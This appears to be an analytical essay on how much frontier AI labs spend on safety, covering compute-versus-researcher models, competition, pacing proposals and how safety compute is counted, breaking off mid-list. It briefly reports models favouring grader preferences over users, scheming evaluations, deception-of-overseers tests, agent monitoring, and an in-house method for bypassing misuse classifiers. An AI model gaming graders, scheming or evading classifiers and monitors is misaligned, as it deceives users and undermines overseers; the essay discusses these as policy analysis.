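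A researcher who designs tests or studies a small model's inner workings needs far fewer chips than a training run that fills a data centre. But most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs, so it would be more useful to compare safety experiments with capability experiments. Anthropic (2026), in the research agenda for its Anthropic Institute, repeats its older view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Experiments on the largest models use a lot of chips whatever their purpose.

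### What pay and training could change

In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying base salaries of more than $400,000. A thousand more researchers at that salary would cost $400 million a year before shares and bonuses, or about 1 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure at its current rate. A lab could therefore hire every safety researcher it thinks good enough and still report spending a tiny share of its budget on safety, because people cost so little compared with chips. This is probably the best defence of the low percentages. It also means that salaries aren't what stops a lab from hiring more.

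High pay should draw more people into the field over time, as software engineers and academics retrain, but in the short run it mostly moves existing researchers between employers. It may also attract the wrong people. Amodei has reportedly worried that the sums on offer could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to Anthropic's mission. Attracting the wrong people is a more serious problem in safety research than in most jobs, because outsiders find it hard to tell whether the work is any good.

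A shortage of mentors is a reason to spend money on training more of them. Suppose 100 senior researchers each take on two juniors, who need two years before they can mentor others, and four in five juniors stay in the field, the share MATS reports for its pre-2025 participants. There would be 260 mentors after two years and 676 after four. The mentoring load and the two years are guesses, but the growth compounds under almost any guesses, so a dollar spent on training now does more than the same dollar spent in 2030. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a formal model of when funders should spend, also favors spending more now.

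*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find. A good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, so some people who now aim to do research could supervise it instead, which may be a cheaper way to start easing the shortage.

A shortage of grantmakers may also limit what money from outside the labs' budgets can do. Anthropic employees say they will give away billions, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes donor advisers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy as well placed to absorb money from people who care about AI safety. But only a few dozen people in the world make grants in the field, and they already can't keep up with its needs.

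Training new safety researchers takes years, so it helps little if dangerous AI arrives first. A lab leader who expects that has to ask what current researchers could do with more resources.

### How researchers and chips combine

The ceiling argument assumes that extra chips are nearly useless without extra researchers. Economists describe how inputs work together with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of labour and equipment into output. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one for AI research in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

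research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same formula and gives the reasoning behind it. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but they need chips to run the tests and find out which ideas work. Without researchers, there would be nothing worth running on the chips.

If safety research works the same way, a team that doubles its chips and hires nobody gets 37 percent more done, since 2^0.45 is about 1.37. Doubling only the staff adds 46 percent, and doubling both doubles the output. Ten times the chips with the same staff gives 2.8 times the research. Returns diminish steeply, but the formula puts no ceiling on output.

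It also makes the talent shortage an argument for more compute, because a lab that can't hire more safety researchers can still give its current ones more chips. An extra chip adds more research when each researcher has fewer chips. If a lab's safety researchers have a quarter as many chips per head as its capability researchers, an extra chip adds about 2.1 times as much research in the safety team as in the capability team (4^0.55).

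Anthropic's remark about compute would mean a smaller exponent on compute for safety work than for AI research in general. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible for AI research in general. Ten times the chips would only double a safety team's output if the exponent on compute were 0.3, but would raise it fivefold if the exponent were 0.7.

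Greenblatt chose these numbers by judgment, with capability research in mind, and trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. He also mentions an alternative formula, CES, in which the inputs can be poor substitutes for each other. In its extreme form, the scarcer input caps output, so a shortage of talent would limit what more money could achieve. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to his own formula. Safety research could be different, particularly if it depends more on a few people's insight than on running many tests.

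### AI agents as researchers

Labour in the formula can come from chips as well as people, because an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can write code and analyse results. If agents could do everything a safety researcher does, a lab that doubled its safety compute could run twice as many agents and give them twice as many chips for experiments. Its research output would also double, because the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 add up to 1, and talent would no longer be a limit. Returns could still diminish, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes that point about capability research, and the same effect would flatten the curve in the model with k.

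Estimates of how much labour AI already supplies rose quickly in 2026. In April, Greenblatt discussed Anthropic's report, based on a staff survey, of a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. He thought it very unlikely that AI was helping as much as if every employee worked four times as fast, and guessed that the equivalent speedup was 1.55 times. Under his formula, a true fourfold gain would make research about 2.15 times as fast.

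METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in a July note that more code isn't the same as more research, since staff may use AI to write code that adds nothing, just because it's fun. METR guessed that Anthropic's research would go twice as fast once its researchers got about 3.5 times as much done, which matches Greenblatt's formula (3.5^0.55 is about 2.0).

METR then spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the results, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR tentatively attributed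 about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, uses the doubling to estimate how much AI multiplies researchers' labour. She reasons that the multiplier must be far more than two, because better algorithms are only part of progress and researchers' labour is only part of what produces them. She estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people, which would mean that AI can relieve a shortage of researchers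 better than hiring can.

Tadepalli thinks METR credits AI with too much of the speed-up. When researchers become more productive, each chip they use becomes more productive too, so a sensible lab gives them more chips. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the speed-up below half. The same logic applies to a safety budget. If agents make a safety team four times as productive, its compute has to grow fourfold before the value of an extra chip falls back to its earlier level. Agents therefore raise the amount a lab should spend on chips for safety, which is the opposite of what the talent argument suggests.

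Anthropic's own figures suggest that its safety teams already use agents heavily. In one week of July 2026, safety work accounted for about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-based research, twice its share of research compute overall. By August, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's research and development tasks, up from under 1 percent in February, though it did none of the measured work fully on its own. Another Claude model did the grading. IT之家 reported both results.

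How far this carries over to safety research depends on the kind of work. Agents do best where the answer is easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Much safety research has no known answers to check against. For example, a researcher who asks whether a model is hiding something can't look up the truth.

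Agents may also replace the junior labour that the field has plenty of and increase demand for the senior people it lacks. Teichman's interviewees found senior engineers far better than juniors at using AI tools, because seniors notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone then has to rewrite it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years and judgment to become more important. Greenblatt's formula doesn't capture this difference because it treats labour as a single quantity. Still, an experienced researcher directing agents instead of several juniors might get much more done without having to train anyone.

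Labs also have to be able to trust the agents. The Decoder reported that Anthropic is "least certain" whether the alignment problem can be solved in a future where AI develops its successors without human help. Rare misbehaviour could become more common and harder to understand with each generation. Some people who want development to stop argue that any AI capable of solving the alignment problem would be too dangerous to trust with it. But agents that are too weak to take over can still run useful experiments under supervision, and the labs have roughly this kind of agent today. How much safety research these agents can add depends on how much of their work senior researchers have time to check.

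## The case that competition holds safety spending down

A lab's leader can sincerely believe the stated odds of catastrophe and still leave useful safety work unfunded. The company would pay for all the extra chips and researchers, while nearly all the benefit would go to people who own none of its shares. It could also lose customers and its technical lead to rivals that didn't raise their own safety spending.

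### What lower risk is worth to shareholders

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A catastrophe that killed everyone would wipe that out, so cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth about $17.5 billion to the shareholders. (It would be worth about $23 billion if the share price already reflected a 25 percent chance of disaster.)

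At $10 million per life, the same one-point cut is worth up to $34 trillion to Americans. The comparison is more reliable for small changes. A cut of a hundredth of a point is worth $175 million to the shareholders and $340 billion to Americans, about 1,900 times as much, not counting anyone abroad. Including the leader's own life adds little, since a one-point cut in one person's risk of death is worth $100,000 at the same rate.

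But $17.5 billion is still a lot of money. Moving 1 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending to safety would cost about $400 million a year at its current rate. Shareholders would break even if that lowered the odds of catastrophe by 0.023 percentage points, about 1/1,100 of a 25 percent risk. Shareholders who believed the 25 percent figure, and thought safety research worked at all well, should want that much spending out of self-interest alone.

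The gap between private and public interests depends on how expensive safety is. Suppose the odds of catastrophe are 25 percent and every k dollars of safety work removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. If k is $1 billion, the best budget is $6.1 billion for Anthropic's shareholders and $13.7 billion for the country. If k is $500 billion, the best budget is zero for the shareholders and $3.7 trillion for the country. So the small private stake explains a low budget well only if safety is very expensive. If safety is cheap, the explanation has to be what a company loses to its rivals by spending more.

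### What a rival changes

For shareholders, cutting the odds of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth about as much as a 1 percent rise in the share price. A lab that loses 10 percent of its value by moving chips out of capability research therefore has to cut the odds by ten points before its owners break even. For Americans as a whole, the same loss would be worthwhile if it cut the odds by 0.005 points.

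Suppose two equal labs can each move some compute to safety. Each move lowers the odds of catastrophe by two points, which adds 2 percent to each lab's value, but the lab that makes it loses 8 percent of its value to the other. A lab that moves compute alone ends up 6 percent worse off, while its rival gains 10 percent. If both do it, their losses to each other cancel and each gains 4 percent. But each lab does better by not moving compute, whatever the other does, so neither moves any. The numbers are invented, but the result is the same whenever a lab loses more to its rival than it gains from the lower risk. Both would be better off under a rule that made them move together.

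Rivals can also undo the safety benefit of a lab's spending. If customers leave a careful lab for a careless one, the careful lab has less influence over the models people use, and total risk may not fall.

Commercial pressure makes the loss of value a real threat. Mills reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to keep improving their models to justify their planned IPO valuations. Labs also have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Quartz notes that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in his January essay.

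Liability law could in principle close some of the gap by making a company pay for the harm it does. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting to keep liability but disagreeing with people who think it is enough by itself. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises the labs, agrees because the incentives are misaligned.

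### What the leaders say about competition

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. He no longer thought investing in risk prevention was enough, and called for deliberately slowing the development of more powerful models so that prevention could keep up. He thinks an extra year or two spent on making models do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk, and that the labs could gain that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" if they coordinated.

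His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the one it could take alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Evaluators can check whether a lab keeps its promises, but their access doesn't move any chips to safety work. The costly part, a limit on how fast companies improve their models, depends on agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. A sincere leader held back by competition would propose this plan, but so could a leader who preferred not to slow down.

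Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product can look like a cartel, and Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause. Felstead also argues, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that fear of antitrust action may deter even joint safety testing and pooled resources. This is a good reason for labs to want government help with an agreement, but it doesn't stop any lab from moving its own chips to safety work.

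When Anthropic published figures on its compute use in September, it said it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. This comes close to saying competition affects how the company divides its chips. But the statement covers several measurements, including how much research AI does, and doesn't give the direction or size of the shift.

The day after Amodei's essay, Altman endorsed pacing AI development. He said that moving the focus to safety would require a sacrifice but would be worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

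### What the labs have given up alone

Since then Anthropic has made some sacrifices without waiting for a law. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

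Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a step like the pretraining delay with its next flagship model.

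Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo runs, estimates that the six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland also estimates that the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

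If these estimates are right, Anthropic lost very little of its lead through the delay, so the delay is weak evidence of whether the company would accept one that set it back much further. It is still evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, that a lab can't do anything alone without falling too far behind.

Amodei also argues that competition can raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have mentioned it, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". It should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see. They can't see how a lab divides its chips unless the lab publishes the figures, so the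 effect on safety's share of compute is probably weak.

Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that its example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices.

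### Taking compute from customers

A lab that moves chips from capability research to safety slows down. But it also has customer compute, and Gan's model asks what happens if the extra safety compute comes from there. Besides its account of how danger and safety knowledge build up, the model makes these assumptions about the 18 months between automated coding and AI that beats the best human experts:

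1. The lab's compute doubles every six months.
2. Models improve with the square root of the compute in capability research, and faster as better models help with the research. Halving the research share cuts the pace to 71 percent of what it was and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.
3. Half of the learning about safety happens without any dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth.
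4. A regulator looks for the split with the lowest probability of catastrophe. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have had over the 18 months, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

The monthly dangers add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). At the starting split, H is about 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent. The best rules that take compute only from customers give these results:

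| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split throughout | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| One fixed split | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | Under 17%, rising to 45% | 51.0% |

Early safety compute protects for longer, and it also costs customers less, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at the start.

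Each of these rules keeps the research share at 50 percent throughout, so in this model a lab could roughly halve the accumulated danger without delaying any capability.

These results follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent, which assumes that safety research works well. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months.

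Low safety budgets may also reflect a plan to spend later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. That would explain why a leader who states high odds of catastrophe spends little on safety now. But CA23 expects the lead to be under a month by then, and in Gan's model late safety work protects against less of the danger. Waiting makes more sense if researchers can learn much more from stronger models than from today's.

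### When capability research should pay

Starting from the fixed split in the table, Gan also compares taking the extra safety compute from capability research with taking it from customers. A point of compute taken from research reduces the danger 25 percent more, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives. But it also delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days.

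That delay makes customers wait for more compute as well as for better models. Once the period ends, the lab no longer needs capability research and can offer those chips to customers. If customers could use all of them, their share would rise from 45 to 95 percent, so every day of delay would be a large loss and the extra safety compute should come from customers. If the freed chips were unsuitable for serving customers, their share would stay at 45 percent, delay would do little harm, and capability research should give up compute too. Taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research only if the customers' share after the period would be above 63.5 percent.

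This threshold applies to a lab that starts with half its compute in capability research. A lab with a larger share there loses proportionately less when it gives up a point. With 65 percent in research, it loses 0.09 months per point, and the threshold rises to 97.4 percent, which is more than customers could receive. Above a research share of about 64 percent, a lab loses less by taking the compute from capability research, whatever happens to the freed chips.

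Anthropic seems to be on the far side of that line. The registration statement for its stock market listing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. The 2025 figure was at least 62 percent, just below the 64 percent line. The 2026 figure isn't conclusive, because it includes free users and internal use, and the research share alone could be below the line. OpenAI put about half of its compute into research in 2025, so it falls on the side where customers should pay.

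So the competition argument applies differently to the two companies. If OpenAI's split is still close to even, it could add safety compute without giving up any of its technical lead. For Anthropic, drawing on the cheapest source would slow it down slightly. At 0.09 months per percentage point, raising safety from 5 to 10 percent of compute would delay the end of the 18 months by about two weeks.

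### How much a rival's pace explains

Leaders who blame competition usually mean the race to build better models. Gan's results suggest that this is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because a lab can move a lot of compute from serving customers to safety and still keep up with its rivals' research.

One reply is that a lab that loses customers also loses ground to its rivals, because revenue pays for the next generation of chips. Gan's model includes neither prices nor a rival that reacts. The 11.5 percent loss of service also looks milder than it is. Under the two-stage rule, customers get 24.2 percent of compute instead of 45 percent until the lab is three-tenths of the way to its final capability, which takes about 12 of the 18 months by the model's equations. For that year, customers would have little more than half the compute they would otherwise get. Because the lab's total compute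 keeps doubling, they would be back to their starting amount after about five months, but a rival's customers would have nearly twice as much by then.

How much revenue the lab would lose depends on how easily customers can leave. Gan cites estimates that, in the short run, demand for the output of language models falls by just over 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. If demand for a single lab's output fell by 1.1 percent, the lab could raise prices enough to cut customer compute from 45 to 24.2 percent of the total and lose only about 5 percent of its revenue. But one lab's customers can go to another lab, so demand would probably fall by more. If it fell by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the lab would lose about a third of its revenue.

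Lost revenue would take a while to reduce a lab's chip supply, at least at Anthropic, which buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance. Investors might react sooner, particularly if the company has just gone public.

Competition explains much better why a lab won't make a very large shift of compute to safety than why it won't make a small one. Raising safety from 5 to 7 percent of compute at customers' expense would reduce the value of their service by about 2 percent in Gan's model and speed up safety learning by about 9 percent. It's hard to believe a loss of that size would let a rival take the market.

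Anthropic also has more room to slow down than most labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slowdown is currently winning the race and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report that METR's review ran from mid-August to late October, so it spans Amodei's September call to slow down. This behavior fits both a leader trapped by competition and one who didn't want to slow down.

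If competition holds safety spending down, lab leaders would probably support rules that bind every lab. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block the training of models whose safeguards haven't kept up, and Altman and Brockman also want progress to depend on sufficient safeguards. This is consistent with the competition argument, but supporting a law commits a lab to little until the law passes.

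### A minimum share for every lab

If competition is what holds safety spending down, a minimum that applies to every lab should raise it, and each lab would lose much less than if it acted alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the American government set such a minimum. In its example, each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including unpublished capability research.

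Publishing the research is meant to save auditors from having to decide what counts as safety. A company gains little advantage from capability research that its rivals can read, and outsiders could spot an obvious violation.

The 25 percent matches the share that ptd asks for, but it would come with a much deeper cut in capability research. In Gan's formula, cutting that research from 50 to 5 percent of compute initially slows it to about a third of its pace, and the 18 months become about 33. Most of the compute taken from research would go to customers, whose share would rise from 45 to 70 percent. The labs would therefore lose much less revenue than under Gan's rules, but they would all slow down together, and by much more.

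The proposal includes three other options. The government could order a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. It could allow them to use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could set a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors enforce it. According to the proposal, the ceiling would be the best rule if the government could run it competently, but it needs more preparation.

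The think tank IFP prefers a conditional version, in which companies would move compute and staff from risky automated research to safety or customer service only after crossing a threshold set in advance. A lab would have less reason to fear crossing the threshold first if it expected the same threshold to bind its rivals.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that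 pacing may slow the country's overall progress little or not at all. If that's right, the rivals that hold down an American lab's safety budget are mostly other American labs, and Congress could bind them all at once.

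## What counts as safety spending and who could check it

Comparing a lab's safety share with its leader's stated odds of catastrophe requires a definition of safety, as would a law making every lab use 25 percent of its compute for safety. The same lab could report a safety share of 4 percent or nearly 30 percent, depending on how it classifies work that also makes models more useful or protects the company's profits.

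### The disputed categories

People disagree most about whether to count training on human feedback as safety spending. In this training, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Many labs treat research on this as safety work, under the name of alignment, because an AI that misreads what people want could do great harm. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents that argument alongside objections to it. People prefer smarter answers, so training a model to please them makes it more capable. Most of the preferences labs collect concern tasks such as writing code and summarising documents, so critics call the work "business alignment". And some preferences aren't worth satisfying, since people often choose things they later regret.

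Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a stronger claim to count as safety spending, because it might one day reveal that a model is hiding something. OpenAI has made the interpretability company Goodfire one of its outside safety assessors. But the stated aims are "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and debugging a training run usually makes the model better as well as safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If the report is right, OpenAI probably saw commercial value in the work beyond safety.

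Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI counts them as safety work. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the subjects that outside organisations tested before GPT-5's release, including working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers and attacking computer systems. The objection is that a test lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result, and that a score for how long a model can work alone also measures how good the lab's product is. Larsen and Dean therefore split a lab's own tests between capability and safety according to whether they help improve models.

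Some of the cost of testing doesn't appear in labs' accounts. According to Chan and Huamani, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from labs, though labs give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

Anthropic uses safeguard classifiers to watch for misuse. One goal in its safety roadmap was to build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. Nobody disputes that classifiers reduce misuse. The case against counting them as safety spending is that they are a cost of selling a dangerous product and do little about a model that escapes control before anyone sells it. Their cost also rises with sales, so a lab that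 counted them would report more safety work whenever it sold more. In Larsen and Dean's example, classifiers use a little over a fifth as much compute as customers, both before and after the lab cuts its capability research.

Monitoring agents raises a similar problem inside the company. Labs use other models to review their research agents' actions and block some of them in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on both practices, and the company cites such measures in its case that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is unlikely. But a lab that uses agents for capability research needs to monitor them anyway, if only to stop them from breaking things. An accountant might reasonably count the monitoring as part of the cost of the work it checks. Larsen and Dean's logs would allow this, because each monitoring job would be linked to that work.

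Information security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. Anthropic includes weight security in its Risk Report, and a stolen model would run without the company's safeguards. But a lab with no interest in safety would still protect its weights, because they are its most valuable property. Counting security as safety spending could greatly change a lab's safety share of staff or budget, but would hardly change its share of compute, since security takes skilled people and very few chips.

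Policy work also uses almost no compute. Anthropic keeps it in a Public Policy organisation with its own priorities, which include model safety. Lobbying for safety rules may reduce the risk, but the same team can lobby for whatever suits the company. IFP takes a broader view and would let labs meet their obligations partly with research that helps society withstand AI's harms, so a lab could count work that doesn't make any model safer.

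### The safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues, who came from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, tried to replace such arguments with data. They use "safetywashing" for presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they tested whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks simply follow its general ability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard capability tests, including school mathematics and medical exam questions.
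2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and 0 means no relation.
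4. They repeated the comparison using the compute that went into training each model, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26.

For scale, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5 percent. In their own data, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5 percent. They called any correlation below 40 percent low.

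Two tests of how well models satisfy human preferences correlated highly with both capability and training compute. The correlations were 78.7 and 79.8 percent for MT-Bench, in which a model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1 and 61.5 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. A lab could therefore raise its scores on both tests by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

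The comparison with 67.5 percent makes this look slightly stronger than it is. The 67.5 percent figure is for pairs of capability tests, but the safety tests are compared with a combined capability score, and any capability test should correlate more closely with that score than with another single test. A combined score that accounts for 71 percent of the variation typically has a correlation of about 84 percent (the square root of 0.71) with the tests that went into it. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it, so users' votes seem to reflect something besides capability.

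The result also can't show what safety research achieved. Companies that can afford larger models can also afford more training on human feedback, so model size and feedback training would rise together even if the feedback itself made models safer. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a safety test is good, because a useless test can be unrelated to capability too.

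For anyone counting safety spending, the most useful finding in "Safetywashing" is that the researchers couldn't easily predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, and there were plausible arguments on both sides for every category. The paper recommends reporting each new safety benchmark's measured correlation with capability. It defines safety research as work on goals that experiments can separate from general capability.

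Newer tests partly answer the charge because they measure behavior that more capability doesn't fix. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what users ask for as one kind of training continues. A lab can't pass off a bigger model as progress on a problem that further training makes worse. But better tests don't settle which projects belong in the safety budget, since a lab can still count training on human feedback as safety work.

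### When any capability benefit disqualifies

Larsen and Dean propose counting compute as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also makes models safer. This covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and the lab's own use of AI to support either.

The aim is a safety spending figure that an auditor can use to verify a slowdown. A lab under a cap on capability research would have a strong incentive to relabel its projects as safety, as would a lab that only wanted to look responsible. A strict rule for what counts as safety makes this harder.

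Counting every project that makes models more capable as capability research removes useful work from the safety total. Suppose a team finds a way to stop models from getting high scores by cheating on their training tasks. The resulting model is more trustworthy and probably more capable, so the whole project counts as capability research. Most work on human feedback would also count that way, as would interpretability research that helps with debugging. Under a cap on capability research, such projects would also compete for a limited allowance with projects that only make models stronger, while pure safety research would face no limit. Labs might then neglect safety methods that are easy to justify commercially, which are also the ones they are most likely to use.

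Larsen and Dean don't apply the rule entirely consistently. They define capability compute as having "any" positive effect, but describe the other research category as having "minimal" effects on capability. They say the exact line isn't important as long as nobody can use the exempt compute for large capability gains. That's true for a cap on capability compute, but the line matters more for measuring other research. In their example, moving two percentage points of a lab's compute across the line would cut capability research from 64 to 62 percent, a decrease of about 3 percent, but raise other research from 4 to 6 percent, an increase of 50 percent.

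Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They say the simplest workable definition would count everything an AI company does, but they exempt some activities, partly so that labs can use the remaining compute for safety. If experts found the line too hard to draw, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities", which would make every lab's safety share zero by definition.

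In Gan's model, committing to a fixed safety share before anybody knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

### One lab, several safety shares

Larsen and Dean's example lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for other research, and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers. Another 2 percent goes to customer use that the lab feeds back into training. The remaining 7 percent is idle, for example because of breakdowns or new chips that aren't running yet.

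If all of the other research is safety work, the lab's safety share is 4 percent of all compute. Research compute is 64 plus 4, or 68 percent of the total, so the same work is about 6 percent of research compute. Adding the classifiers gives 8 percent of all compute. Under a looser rule, some of the 64 points would count as safety as well:

| What counts as safety | Measured against | Safety share |
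|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute except idle chips | 8.6% |
| Other research and a tenth of capability research | Research compute | 15.3% |
| Other research and a quarter of capability research | Research compute | 29.4% |

The lab does the same work in every row. It could count a third of its research compute as safety spending, close to what Bengio and colleagues asked for in 2024, by relabelling 29 percent of its capability research as mixed-purpose work that also improves safety. An outsider couldn't easily call that dishonest, because much of the research might do both.

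The strict figure isn't a minimum either, because other research includes anything that barely affects capability, and some of that could be product design with no bearing on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. That share happens to match the second row, but the company used its own counting rules.

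### How an outsider could check the figure

Brundage (2026) and his co-authors, in a paper on auditing AI developers, write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading companies' claims about safety and security are accurate. Larsen and Dean's answer for compute has four steps:

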